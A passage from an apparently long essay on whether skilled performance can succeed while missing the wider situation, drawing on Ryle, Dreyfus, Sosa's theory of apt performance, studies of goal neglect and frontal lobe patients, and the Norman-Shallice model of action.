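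Ryle concluded that the intelligence of a skilled act lies in how it is performed. He distinguished skills from habits, which people acquire through drill without having to think about what they are doing. A novice climber develops skill by trying what he has learned on new rock, correcting himself and thinking about what he is doing. He must pay close attention to the rock, but not to his reason for being on the mountain. By Ryle's standard, a climber who is alert to every loose hold is climbing intelligently even if he hasn't heard that his expedition has been called off.

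In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle had attacked. They argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, namely that some particular way of riding is a way to ride. Someone could learn that fact by watching a cyclist and still fall off, so they added that the rider must know it under a *practical mode of presentation*. Roughly, she must think of that way of riding as something for her to do. Their case rested largely on the grammar of phrases such as "knows how" and "knows where", and Mylopoulos describes critics who doubt that studying grammar can tell us what a psychological capacity is like.

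Intellectualists identify skill with knowledge of facts, but the facts they have in mind are about ways of performing the task, so their view doesn't require skilled people to know more about the situation. Evans knew that inching the needle up was a way to find the highest steady reading. Whether we treat that as a fact she knew or as a trained ability, it has nothing to do with bombs. The dispute between Ryle's followers and the intellectualists therefore barely affects the argument about missing the situation.

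### Dreyfus and McDowell

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher influenced by Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, seems to leave less room for a skilled person to fail to grasp the situation. He thought that beginners follow rules, but experts respond directly to the situation as a whole, without deliberating or representing a goal. Gehrman and Schwenkler's *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* describes what he called *absorbed coping*, in which an expert feels that something is slightly off and moves to put it right, without knowing in advance what "right" will be. Dreyfus liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later.

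Dreyfus had been developing this view since at least the 1980s, and he later used it to criticise John McDowell. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell had argued that the conceptual capacities we use to think about and criticise our reasons are already at work in perception, before we reflect. In a 2005 address to American philosophers, Dreyfus objected that this did not fit what expert action is like. McDowell answered that using concepts does not require stepping back to deliberate. An expert can act instantly and still act for a reason, which she could give if asked.

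Dreyfus needs a way to distinguish an expert absorbed in her task from someone on autopilot, and Gehrman and Schwenkler try to supply one for him. In their example, a woman drives to work on Monday well rested, with her phone in her bag. She changes gear smoothly and judges the yellow lights well. On Tuesday she is tired and arguing by text message. She grinds the gears, brakes hard at a red light and arrives at the office, where she realises she has a regular Tuesday appointment across town. She is absorbed in driving on Monday but in the argument on Tuesday. They say the two drives feel quite different to her and that a passenger could tell them apart.

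But their Tuesday driver drives badly as well as going to the wrong place. Suppose instead that on Tuesday she is rested and attentive too, and drives as well as she did on Monday, but has forgotten what day it is. Until she parks, the drive looks and feels the same as Monday's. Dreyfus could say that she responded perfectly to the road and the traffic. Then "the situation as a whole" means only the whole of the task she is absorbed in, and he can agree that an expert might miss everything beyond it. Or he could say that she is an expert at driving and less of an expert at getting through her week. Gehrman and Schwenkler point out that on Monday she is coping expertly under several descriptions, such as changing gear and driving to work. On this Tuesday she would be coping expertly under some descriptions but not under "going where I'm expected". That seems to be his best answer, and it is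 close to Anscombe's.

Dreyfus has a harder time explaining how she could discover her mistake before she parks. Gallagher and Varga report that, in his view, an expert can stay on automatic pilot until she detects something going wrong. If her drive to the wrong place goes smoothly, she has nothing to detect.

McDowell can explain how a question would help. If a passenger asks at a red light where they are going, the driver will say "to work, it's Tuesday", and may well notice her mistake. She already had the capacities she needed to correct it, but having them did not ensure that she would use them. She has the concept of an appointment and knows that she has one on Tuesdays, but she still drives to the office. If conceptual understanding pervades everything she does, McDowell still needs to explain why this piece of it had no effect. Neither he nor Dreyfus describes a mechanism that determines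 when an expert's wider knowledge guides what she does.

### Thinking while moving

Psychologists and philosophers who study the control of action have tried to describe such mechanisms. An older view, which Dreyfus shared, is that control becomes almost entirely automatic as people become expert. Mylopoulos describes experiments that seem to support this view. Skilled footballers and novices dribble a ball while doing nothing else, while reporting which side of the foot last touched the ball whenever they hear a tone, and while counting backwards in twos. The skilled players get much worse when they have to attend to their feet but hardly worse when they count. Novices get much worse when they count and slightly better when they attend to their feet.

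The skilled players evidently don't need to think about their feet, but they may still need to think about the game. These experiments can't rule that out, because nobody in them had to decide whether to pass or notice that a teammate had fallen over. Critics of the automatic view have argued that a player might do best to ignore her feet because she needs her attention for the game.

*Cognition in Skilled Action* (Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, 2016) builds a theory called Mesh around that idea. At first, a learner has to give most of her attention to her movements. With practice, much of the movement becomes automatic, and she can use the freed attention to follow what is happening around her and anticipate what will happen next. She uses this awareness to choose a strategy and set details such as timing, force or target, and automatic processes carry most of it out. She may still have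 to control a difficult movement deliberately, however often she has practised it. A batter facing a ball at 140 kilometres an hour has no time to reason about her swing, but Gallagher and Varga note that she can still place the shot to suit the state of the game.

Christensen and Bicknell studied this kind of control by mountain biking. Christensen, who had ridden for several years but still had a beginner's technique, was the subject, and Bicknell, a very experienced rider, taught him. Christensen had to cope with major changes in technique and a change of bike, on rocky slopes and over logs. The two reasoned that automatic processes adapt too slowly to such large changes, and that ordinary deliberation is too slow on a moving bike. So if he coped fairly well, he must have been using some faster kind of thinking that he had developed by riding. By their account he did cope. He worked out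 how a new technique or bike would affect a problem, formed a plan, and monitored it as he rode, sometimes changing it or giving up halfway.

They take this to count against Bratman's view that people who form an intention mostly settle the question and stop reconsidering it. Bratman's examples were mostly undemanding, such as going to the library. On a steep descent, with little information and a real chance of injury, a rider who stopped asking whether to continue would be a worse rider. So in risky activities, judging whether to go on can be part of the skill itself, which qualifies the claim that skill is only about performing the task. The philosopher Ernest Sosa treats judging whether to attempt something as a separate level of competence.

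Christensen also understood a key technique and thought he was using it, but Bicknell could see that he wasn't. His general understanding didn't guide how he controlled his movements, which is nearly the opposite of the calutron operators' case.

The study's only learner helped invent the theory it supports, and he and his instructor interpreted the results. It is reasonable evidence that people can solve problems in this way while moving, but it can't show how common this is or whether experts rely on it. It also provides little evidence about the role of the encompassing situation, since Christensen knew why he was on the hillside. Mesh requires awareness of features relevant to the task, such as the angle of a log, and a rider could have that awareness without realizing he was trespassing.

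Ellen Fridland, another philosopher of skill, thinks that theories like these can still underestimate the body. In some of them, such as David Papineau's, a person makes the intelligent decisions in advance and the motor system merely executes them. *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019) quotes Fridland's conclusion that it is "unsustainable" to treat motor control as brute and unintelligent in this way. People improve their movements by building models of their actions, and the resulting control can be both automatic and flexible.

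Mylopoulos and Pacherie explain that she connects this control to a person's plans by distinguishing a *general* intention, such as to hit the bullseye, from a *practical* intention that specifies the means, such as to throw the dart. The motor system works out how to execute the nearest practical intention. If I walk up to the wrong dartboard in the middle of someone else's match, my motor system will still adjust for the weight of the dart and my stance. These adjustments, however intelligent, serve the throw I have decided on, and however much they improved, I would not learn from them that I am in the wrong match.

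### Blindness as a price of skill

So far, it has seemed that people can be skilled without grasping the situation. Shepherd argues that some insensitivity may even help to make them skilled. He begins with an ideal expert, who succeeds because she handles reasons well. She looks for considerations that bear on what to do, recognises and weighs them, settles on a plan and carries it out. The novelist David Foster Wallace described Roger Federer winning a point against Rafael Nadal as if he had planned it four or five shots ahead. If Federer did win that way, he won by reasoning better about the rally.

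But weighing reasons takes time and effort, and people have limited amounts of both. An expert can go faster by making some steps automatic, but those steps then become rigid. Shepherd's example is a hungry person who can go to her kitchen or out to a street of restaurants, and then has to choose a place and a dish. She could compare all the options each time, but after enough visits to a kebab shop, she may go straight there whenever she feels hungry. This saves her a lot of thought, but she will also go there when a better restaurant is offering free dinners.

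The same trade-off exists in any skilled activity, so an expert who wants to do as well as she can overall may have to accept mistakes that a slower, more thoughtful person would avoid. Shepherd thinks accepting them can be perfectly rational. He also notes that once a step has become automatic, an expert is less likely to think about it even when she has plenty of time. Two people may be about equally skilled while one is far more sensitive to reasons than the other. For example, a baseball pitcher who has mastered a single pitch may get as many batters out as a rival who studies each batter.

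Shepherd discusses reasons that belong to the activity, such as where an opponent is standing. A calutron operator never learned to weigh the purpose of the uranium as a reason, so becoming good at her job didn't make her less sensitive to it. Shepherd's trade-off applies better to the cook who pours the sauce from habit. Not stopping to consider each plate lets the cook serve a full restaurant, but it also leads him to poison a guest.

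This drawback need not always be so great. Shepherd cites experiments in which people learned to switch tasks more readily because they were rewarded for switching, or because they had learned that certain stimuli signaled a likely switch. He suggests that people can learn to *start thinking* automatically in response to a cue. If so, a cook could train himself to stop whenever he sees writing on an order slip. But someone has to know in advance which cues matter, and he would not stop for a blank slip.

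According to Mylopoulos, experts decide when to think by using *metacognition*, the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own mental processes in order to control them. She proposes that experts are especially good at judging how much deliberate control they need at a given moment, which would explain why they don't always act automatically. But an expert who relies on how well her performance is going may misjudge how much control she needs if she is performing the wrong action well.

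### What should survive

These theories predict different behavior from an expert who has lost track of the situation. The driver who is going smoothly to her office on the wrong day might, for example, find a street closed.

If Dreyfus is right, she should cope with a familiar kind of road closure without reflecting, and her mistake about the day should last longest when the drive is easy. He allowed that experts have to monitor themselves in difficult or unfamiliar conditions, so a confusing diversion might make her think, and thinking might remind her of the appointment. McDowell should expect her to be able to say throughout what she is doing and why, even if her answer is wrong. A person who drove well but could give no answer at all would be a much harder case for him. Stanley and Williamson should expect her to keep her knowledge of how to drive. Unlike Ryle, they would have trouble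 with someone who kept the skill after losing every piece of knowledge that could constitute it.

According to Mesh, how well she drives depends on how she lost track of the situation. If she is paying attention to the road and is wrong only about the day, her awareness, strategy and movements should work together as usual, and she will find a good detour, though to the wrong place. If she is lost in thought, she should still steer and change gear competently but choose a poor detour, because strategy depends on the attention she is giving to something else. Fridland would expect even the inattentive driver to do more than follow fixed routines, for example by braking earlier on a wet road and allowing for a heavy load in the back.

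Mesh and Shepherd's account differ most over where rigidity should appear. In Mesh, automatic processes mainly handle execution, so execution should outlast strategy. Shepherd thinks any step can become automatic, including the choice of what to do. The driver may associate weekday mornings with the office so firmly that she never considers going anywhere else, while she still thinks hard about which lane to take. We would then have to predict what she will keep from what she has practised, not from how high up it comes in her plan.

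## Can a performance be skilled and still badly chosen?

The driver who heads smoothly for her office on the wrong day drives well, but she should not be making that drive. Ernest Sosa, a philosopher at Rutgers University, assesses performances in a way that separates these two verdicts. He developed this approach to explain knowledge. He thinks a judgement is an attempt to get something right, much as a shot is an attempt to hit a target, and that we can assess both in the same way.

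### Shooting well and choosing the shot

An archer's shot is *accurate* if it hits the target and *adroit* if it shows her skill. Greco, reviewing Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), describes a well-aimed arrow that one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but her skill does not explain why it hit. Sosa calls a shot *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.

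Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts. In *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*, Carter and McKenna illustrate them with his example of driving. A driver keeps her *skill* even while asleep or drunk. She is in the right *shape* if she is awake, sober and alert, and in the right *situation* if she has control of a car on a decent road. Her success is apt only if it comes from all three. Sosa uses "situation" to mean the conditions that affect whether she can drive well, which is much narrower than the encompassing situation. The driver who has forgotten what day it is has the skill, is alert and has a good road, so her drive to the office is apt.

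A hunter has to choose her shots, unlike archers in a competition, who have to shoot when their turn comes. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Sosa imagined Diana, the huntress, taking a long shot in the dark while drunk. He thought that her shot could be apt if it succeeded through sheer dexterity, but still be badly selected. How much risk she should accept depends on the hunt. With a full quiver, she can risk a long shot. With one arrow left, and better targets likely to appear at closer range, she should wait. Holding back is therefore part of her performance, and she can do too much of it. Nobody would be impressed by a hunter who hardly ever missed because she shot only at targets a foot away.

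It is puzzling how a drunken shot in the dark could be apt if aptness requires good shape and a good situation. Sosa told Marshall that such a shot might have an extremely low chance of success, which makes a hit sound like luck. Carter, in *De Minimis Normativism*, relates a more careful version from Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015). A huntress who has drunk a lot of wine shoots at a rabbit in twilight fog, believing she will probably miss. But she is so good that she is reliable enough even then. Her skill explains the hit, but she misjudged her chances when she decided to shoot.

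A shot is *fully apt* if the archer's competent assessment of her chances guides her to an apt shot. Carter's example is the basketball player Stephen Curry, practising free throws late at night and close to the point where fatigue would ruin his form. His next shot goes in and is apt, but he has no idea how close he is to that point and would have shot even if he had passed it. So the shot is not fully apt. Now suppose Curry has learned to recognise the signs of fatigue and correctly judges that he is still fit to shoot, but tosses a coin to decide whether to do it. This shot isn't fully apt either, because his judgement didn't guide him to take it.

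An operator at Y-12 who settled for modest readings when she was tired was using something like this second level of competence, because she adjusted her target to her condition.

### What the assessment leaves out

Diana shows how someone can shoot excellently and still choose her shots badly, in her case by misjudging whether she will hit. Sosa holds that when we assess an attempt as an attempt, the only risk that matters is the risk of missing its own aim. Whether the arrow feeds a starving family or kills a man doesn't affect how good a shot it was. An assassin who picks his moment well and shoots well has made a fully apt shot, even if it is also "a horrible murder".

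Colonel Nicholson succeeds at both levels, since he judged competently where a bridge would stand and then built it well. The cook who wasn't told about the allergy may also have judged correctly that he could make a perfect peanut sauce. Both missed facts about what their success would do, and Sosa's assessment of the chances of success does not cover those facts.

According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, Sosa deliberately separates the assessment of a judgement from what he calls intellectual ethics, which includes the question of whether an inquiry was worth starting. Someone can know a trivial truth as well as anything can be known and still have wasted their time finding it out. In a review of Sosa's *Knowing Full Well*, Morton (2011) used a similar point to question the value of the second level, since a person can think very hard about whether and how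 to answer a question of little worth.

We could try to extend Sosa's scheme to wider aims. If Diana hunts to feed her family, she is also attempting to feed them, and we can ask whether shooting this deer is likely to achieve that. This follows Anscombe's series of answers to "Why?", and it identifies some mistakes, such as the innocent pumper's failure to supply drinking water.

But eventually we reach an aim that serves no further aim, and Diana can't learn whether that aim is worth having by estimating her chances of success. Such estimates also leave out side effects that don't bear on her aims. Her shot might bring down the deer and feed the family, but also stampede the rest of the herd through a neighbour's camp. If she has no aims concerning the camp, the stampede doesn't lower her chances of achieving what she wants. To count it against her shot, we need a standard that applies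 whether or not she cares about her neighbour, and Sosa's theory of attempts was never meant to provide one.

### What a performer may take for granted

Even a performer who assesses only her chances of success can't consider everything they depend on. A baseball fielder playing under lights has to consider how tired she is and how far away the ball is, but not the power supply. If the lights stay on, Sosa gives her full credit for the catch, even if they very nearly failed and she had no idea. He calls working lights a *background condition*, meaning something that must hold for her skill, shape and situation to be in place. In *Reflection and Security* (2019) and in his 2021 book, he argued that performers may assume such conditions hold unless something indicates otherwise.

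Carter imagines a case in which the arena's lighting, a background condition for Curry's shot, nearly fails. While Curry prepares for his 113th free throw in a row, a beaver outside is gnawing through a utility pole. If it takes its next bite on the left, the pole will bring down the power lines and the arena will go dark. It bites on the right, and Curry scores. On Sosa's view, this shot can be fully apt but the one Curry took while tired could not be, even though he was equally unaware in both cases of how close he came to failing.

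Greco doubts that the fielder needs to assume anything about the lights. Sosa might mean that she must assume they will stay on, or only that she is allowed not to know whether they will. Greco argues that the permission is enough without the assumption. That seems right, because we would judge the innocent pumper no differently if he had consciously assumed that the water was clean.

A pilot who trusted her fuel supply the way the fielder trusts the lights would be negligent, although she needs fuel to perform well just as the fielder needs light. Probability alone cannot explain the difference, because she might be negligent even if an empty tank were less likely than a power cut. Part of Sosa's explanation is that the conditions for good performance depend on what people care about in each activity. Checking the fuel is part of flying, but nobody wants a fielder to inspect the wiring.

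People expect much more checking from pilots because the check is easy, the pilot is in a good position to make it, and people may die if she doesn't. Sosa sets aside such consequences when he assesses a shot. He can count them here only if arriving safely is part of the aim of flying, which it presumably is. So default trust becomes negligence when there is a warning or when checking is part of the job, and what belongs to the job depends partly on how bad a failure would be.

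Some failures would escape any check. Sosa imagines Simone, an ace fighter pilot whose superiors often put her in a flight simulator without telling her. Today she really is flying, but she would believe that even in the simulator. Sosa used to say that people in her position know what they are doing only at the lower level. Hilary Kornblith objected that if nearly being wrong doesn't spoil their lower-level knowledge, it shouldn't spoil their higher-level knowledge either. Carter and McKenna reply on Sosa's behalf that assessing the conditions for flying well requires being able to tell whether they hold, while flying well does not. In 2021 Sosa changed his mind and allowed that Simone knows at both levels, though not securely. His later verdict seems better, at least as far as negligence goes, because Simone isn't negligent if she has no sign that anything is wrong and no test she could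 run.

It is harder to draw a precise line between what performers must monitor and what they may ignore. Carter points out that normal air pressure is a background condition of nearly every sport, since nobody can play without breathable air. But a drop in pressure can also stiffen the joints, and players are supposed to watch for stiffness just as they watch for fatigue. Air pressure then falls on both sides of Sosa's line. If Sosa required players to monitor it, he would soon be asking too much of them. Carter suggests asking instead whether a risk is *de minimis*, or small enough to ignore without negligence, and he uses the theory of social norms to work this out. *Hoops and Barns* (Kelp, Boult and colleagues, 2017) also distinguishes negligible risks from the rest, on the grounds that Sosa's original definition wrongly required a fully apt performance to be safe from failure. Any such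 test will have to treat the pilot and the fielder differently even when the failures they face are equally unlikely.

### Does a bad choice make the performance worse?

Other critics doubt that judging the chances is a second level of performance. Sylvan, in *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?*, describes Dave, who was a professional skateboarder in his teens but has not been on a board for fifteen years. Old friends bet him $50 that he can no longer do a certain trick. If he fails, he has to buy them all dinner at the most expensive restaurant in town, which he can't afford. He ought to worry that he has forgotten how, but he is brazenly confident, tries it, and does it perfectly. Sylvan agrees that Dave may have decided badly, but good grounds for his confidence would not have made the trick any better.

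Sosa replied that we can view a performance as a deed or as an aiming, and that poor judgement does make an aiming worse. A tennis player who tries a risky stroke when an easy angled shot would obviously win the point has played badly, even if the ball goes in. Sylvan thinks this is the wrong kind of example, because the player was not reliable enough at that stroke. A better test would be a player who is as good as ever but has misleading evidence that she has become less skilled. If she ignores the evidence and plays anyway, her strokes seem no worse.

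Sylvan seems right about the trick. The example is a less clear test of Dave's judgement, because his decision is foolish largely because of the price of the dinner, which Sosa would not count when assessing an attempt at a trick. Sosa could accept that the trick was excellent as a deed, and Sylvan accepts that the decision may have been poor. They disagree about whether a poor decision counts against the performance. If Sylvan is right that it doesn't, a person can perform perfectly while choosing badly.

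Sylvan also argues that someone can be both fully apt and negligent. Suppose a pilot's fuel gauge wrongly reads empty, but she can reliably sense from the way the plane handles that there is fuel left. She ignores the gauge and lands safely. Her assessment was competent in that it reliably tracks the real risk, yet she dismissed a serious warning. Carter and McKenna's account of guidance suggests an answer. Roughly, they say that a person's second-level competence guides her only if she treats reasons to doubt her reliability as reasons to doubt the result, which the pilot does not do. Sylvan would probably reply that this requires her to respect the evidence, which is different from being good at hitting a target. That reply has some force, but we can still require pilots to do both.

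Henderson and Horgan (2013), in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, object that sensitivity to risk is already part of ordinary skill, so Sosa has no separate level to add. An experienced hunter may see only a large deer in a clearing, with the wind in her face, and not think about the odds at all. Her training has made her quick to shoot in good conditions and slow to shoot in bad ones. Similarly, a biologist who glimpses a bird in an Appalachian cove forest may feel inclined to call it a pine grosbeak and then hesitate. She hesitates because she has absorbed how unlikely that species is there, and she needs no belief about her own reliability to do so.

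Sosa can accept much of this, since he allows the assessment to be implicit. Morton complained that it was unclear whether an unconscious mechanism counts as an assessment, and Henderson and Horgan's hunter shows why this matters. If it counts, the hunter has Sosa's second level without reflecting; otherwise, many experts lack that level and seem to perform no worse.

Still, Henderson and Horgan distinguish the capacity to send an arrow where one aims from the capacity to tell when to shoot, though they insist that real competence includes both. Curry could throw superbly and judge his own fatigue poorly, whether we call that one defective skill or two skills of different quality. Carter (2023), in *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, defends keeping the levels separate. We can describe someone as carrying out a bad choice well as long as one capacity can be good while the other is poor.

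### Ten good steps and one bad reading

How much bad choices reduce a skilled performer's success is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a mechanic works out why a car won't start and then replaces a part in ten steps. The job succeeds only if her diagnosis and all ten steps are right, and her chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others. If she gets each step right 99% of the time, she gets all ten right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If her diagnosis is right 60% of the time, she succeeds in about 54% of her jobs (0.90 × 0.60).

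| Each step right | Diagnosis right | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | about 54% |
| 99.9% | 60% | about 59% |
| 99% | 90% | about 81% |

If she made a tenth as many errors on each step, her success rate would rise by only five percentage points. Even with no slips, she would succeed in only 60% of her jobs. If she instead diagnosed 90% of jobs correctly, her success rate would rise by 27 points.

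An inspector who watched her replace parts, but never asked why she was replacing them, would see her do 99% of the steps correctly. With her original diagnosis rate, she would flawlessly fit the wrong part in about 36% of all her jobs. These jobs make up nearly four-fifths of her failures, and the inspector would find no fault in any of them. Someone who scores an AI agent step by step on a long task could miss the same kind of failure.

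Real steps are rarely independent. A tired mechanic may diagnose badly and fumble the bolts on the same day. But the comparison holds however the errors are related. The original mechanic succeeds between 50% and 60% of the time, the one with better steps between 59% and 60%, and the one with the better diagnosis between 80% and 90%.

The more important assumption is that she makes her diagnosis once and never returns to it. If she takes out the old part, sees nothing wrong with it and reconsiders, one of the ten steps has given her a chance to correct the diagnosis. But a mechanic who has learned to remove parts quickly and cleanly may not look at them.

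## What do brain injury and sleepwalking show?

The mechanic who fits parts perfectly but misdiagnoses cars is hypothetical, and so is the sharp line between her diagnosis and her ten steps. Some people with brain injuries come close to being real examples, because they can do each part of a job and still fail at the whole.

### Six tasks and a shopping list

By the 1980s, neuropsychologists knew of patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, who did well on standard tests but badly in daily life. A likely reason, according to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, is that standard tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. The examiner does most of that for them by setting one problem at a time and telling them when to stop.

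Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, neuropsychologists in London, devised tests that left the organising to the patient. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), they described three people whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two also did well on various tests meant to detect frontal damage.

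In the Six Elements Test, patients had 15 minutes for six easy tasks, such as doing sums and naming pictures. There wasn't time to finish them all, and patients were supposed to do some of each, so they had to keep breaking off from tasks that were going well. The Multiple Errands Test took place in a shopping street near the National Hospital. Patients had to buy a brown loaf, a packet of fruit pastilles and a few other things, and find out some information to write on a postcard. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible.

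All three had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed the right intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it. Seeing a baker's window can remind a shopper to buy bread, but nothing on a page of sums will remind a patient that he has spent long enough on it. In Pacherie's terms, such a patient has the distal intention to do some of each task but doesn't form the proximal intention to stop this one and start another.

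A patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, had comparable trouble with his whole life. He was a successful accountant until he was 35, when surgeons removed a large tumour along with tissue from the underside of both frontal lobes. Afterwards his IQ was well above average, and he passed the usual tests of frontal lobe function. But against advice, he went into business with a disreputable partner and became bankrupt. He also lost one job after another and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared menus and seating, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide.

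Many uninjured people go bankrupt and divorce, so the way EVR chose restaurants may be more telling than his bankruptcy or divorce. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later found that he could suggest sensible ways of handling imaginary social problems and foresee what would follow from them. He seems to have known in general what a prudent person would do, but it is less clear what he understood about his own business partner. He may have seen the danger without being moved by it, or he may never have connected the warnings with his own decision.

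After the studies of the single patient EVR and of Shallice and Burgess's three patients, Daniel Tranel and colleagues (2007) tried the two tests on larger groups in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. Nine of their patients had damage on both sides of this region, which lies low and near the midline of the frontal lobes. They compared these nine with eight patients who had damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, seventeen with damage further back and twenty people with no brain damage.

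The Six Elements Test did not separate the groups. The ventromedial patients attempted 3.7 tasks on average and the uninjured people 4.9, a difference small enough to be chance. The errands, which the Iowa team had moved to a shopping mall, worked better:

| Group | Average errors in the mall |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 5.9 |
| Damage further back | 4.5 |
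| No brain damage | 3.4 |

The brain-damaged groups did not differ on standard tests such as card sorting, in which a person must work out a sorting rule that the examiner changes without warning. So Tranel and colleagues confirmed that errands can reveal a problem these tests miss. But they found the differences on the errands too modest to diagnose individual patients, and even the healthy shoppers made several errors each.

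A patient might also fail these tests by making a poor plan rather than by failing to carry out a good one. An abstract from the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* reports a study that tried to tell these apart, using a modified Six Elements Test. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly mainly because they broke the rules of the task, rather than because of their strategies.

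### Knowing the rule and ignoring it

John Duncan, a psychologist in Cambridge, and his colleagues found a simpler way to observe someone understanding an instruction but not following it. In the task they described in 1996, pairs of letters and digits flash up side by side. The participant reads out the letters on one side and ignores the digits. Late in each trial, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means the participant should read from the right for the rest of the trial, and a minus means the left.

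Many patients with frontal damage ignored the sign and went on reading from the same side. So did some healthy volunteers, mostly those who scored well below average on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Yet they could explain what the sign meant. Duncan used the term *goal neglect* for this failure to act on a requirement that one can state. It was most common when the task was new, when there were several requirements to meet and when nobody pointed out mistakes. *Binet's Error* notes that experimenters check carefully beforehand that participants understand and remember the instructions.

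In 2008 Duncan's group tested whether people neglect the sign because reading fast-moving letters leaves no attention to spare for it. They changed only how much they told people at the start. They described extra rules, then said that the next block of trials would not require those rules. Participants neglected the remaining rules more often, even though they had no more to do on each trial. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports that people missed more targets when they had learned four rules than when they had learned two, although only one rule applied at a time.

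Duncan's explanation is that a person has to turn instructions into a kind of mental program, which separates the parts of a task and specifies when each rule applies. More instructions make the program harder to build, and a rule can get left out even though the person still remembers the words. A cook who has just heard twelve instructions about tonight's menu might fail to act on the one about peanuts, even when preparing a plate to which the other eleven don't apply.

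*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) measured how often people neglect rules that they can still state. Eighty-eight adults were given two tasks with five rules each and questioned until they had every rule right. A rule counted as neglected if someone then followed it on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. By this admittedly arbitrary standard, people neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of these cases they could still state the rule correctly at the end. Scores correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence, and leaving out the rules that people had forgotten did not change the correlation.

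The other 35% of cases may have involved ordinary forgetting. Someone who can answer a question about a rule may also not have been aware of it while breaking it, because the question itself may have reminded him. But he had understood and retained the rule, so in most cases the failure must have come between understanding and action. Telling him the rule again would give him no new information, although a reminder at the right moment might help.

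Goal neglect is most common in people with low fluid intelligence, but Shallice and Burgess's patients had good intelligence scores, which suggests that they had a different problem. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to distinguish the two problems. In the study, 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 people without brain damage imagined applying for a job in a hotel. Each person had nine minutes to divide equally among three sorting tasks. On average, the patients missed the ideal three minutes per task by a total of 335 seconds, and the others by 158. Differences in fluid intelligence did not explain the gap.

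The same study tested a popular explanation, that patients become immersed in one job and forget to do the other two. On a computer, the patients took about two-thirds of a second longer to switch tasks after twelve trials of the same kind than after four. The longer run did not slow people without brain damage. So the patients did have more trouble switching away from a task they had been doing for a while, but those who had the most trouble did no worse than the others on the hotel task (the correlation was −0.01). Smith and colleagues concluded that people probably fail at lifelike tasks for many reasons, because such tasks combine many abilities and damage to any of them can impair performance.

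### Routines in competition

In 1983, the French neurologist François Lhermitte described a disorder he called *utilisation behaviour*. When he put a jug and a glass in front of certain patients with frontal lobe damage, they poured themselves water and drank it, though nobody had asked them to. A patient who was already wearing glasses might put on a second pair. The patients handled the objects competently but had no reason to use them.

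The patients may have had a reason, however. A doctor who silently holds out a jug and a glass seems to want something, and some patients said they thought they were supposed to use the objects. Shallice and colleagues addressed this in 1989 by giving a patient other tasks while ordinary objects lay within reach. He still picked up a pack of cards and dealt from it. Shallice and Cipolotti, in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, call this the incidental form of the disorder, in which the patient uses an object when the examiner has explicitly asked him to do something else. This form is much harder to explain as a polite attempt to do what the examiner wants.

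Donald Norman and Shallice had already proposed a model of action, best known from a 1986 paper, that can explain such cases:

1. People store routines for practised actions, such as pouring water or dealing cards.
2. Objects, places and thoughts activate these routines, so that seeing a pack of cards makes dealing more likely.
3. Routines that need the same hands, or that otherwise conflict, inhibit one another, and the most active one takes control. Norman and Shallice called this competition *contention scheduling*.
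4. When routine won't do, a *supervisory system* in the prefrontal cortex strengthens the routines that suit the person's goal or weakens their rivals. It does not move the hands itself, and can only bias the competition.

Suppose the cook's routine for adding peanut sauce has a strength of 8 and his routine for leaving it off has a strength of 5. Without intervention, the stronger routine prevails and he adds the sauce. If the supervisory system adds 4 to the routine for leaving it off, he leaves it off and the plate is safe. But if this boost comes a second late, or fades while he is stirring, he adds the sauce and can truthfully say that he knew not to.

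Shallice and Cipolotti describe a real difficulty in keeping a routine active, because its activation fades over several seconds unless something boosts it again. Patients with damage near the midline of the frontal lobes seem bad at supplying the boost. When asked simply to count tones that came slowly, such patients made errors 13% of the time, compared with 1.6% for healthy people.

The neuropsychologist Elisa Ciaramelli described a patient, LG, whose behaviour fits the model closely. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that she asked him to walk from the centre of his home town to his workplace. He set off correctly, then turned towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he got there, he could say where he should have been. With frequent reminders of his destination, he found his way. *Keeping the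 goal in mind* (Spiers, 2008) compares his trouble to the pull of the sirens on Odysseus.

LG is very like the driver who heads for her office on the wrong day. He walked normally, but a routine determined where he was going. His case supports Shepherd's suggestion that any step can become automatic, including the choice of what to do.

The supervisory system biases the competition towards the right routine, but this doesn't explain what identifies the right routine or detects when help is needed. Adding a second supervisor would raise the same problem. Shallice and Cipolotti partly accept this, since they divide the system's work into processes such as switching, monitoring and checking, which they assign to different frontal areas. The model is more useful for showing how someone can know what to do, have a practised routine for doing it, and still do something else.

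### Acting while asleep

LG could say where he should have gone. In an *automatism*, a person does something complex without normal consciousness or control, and often can't answer questions about it.

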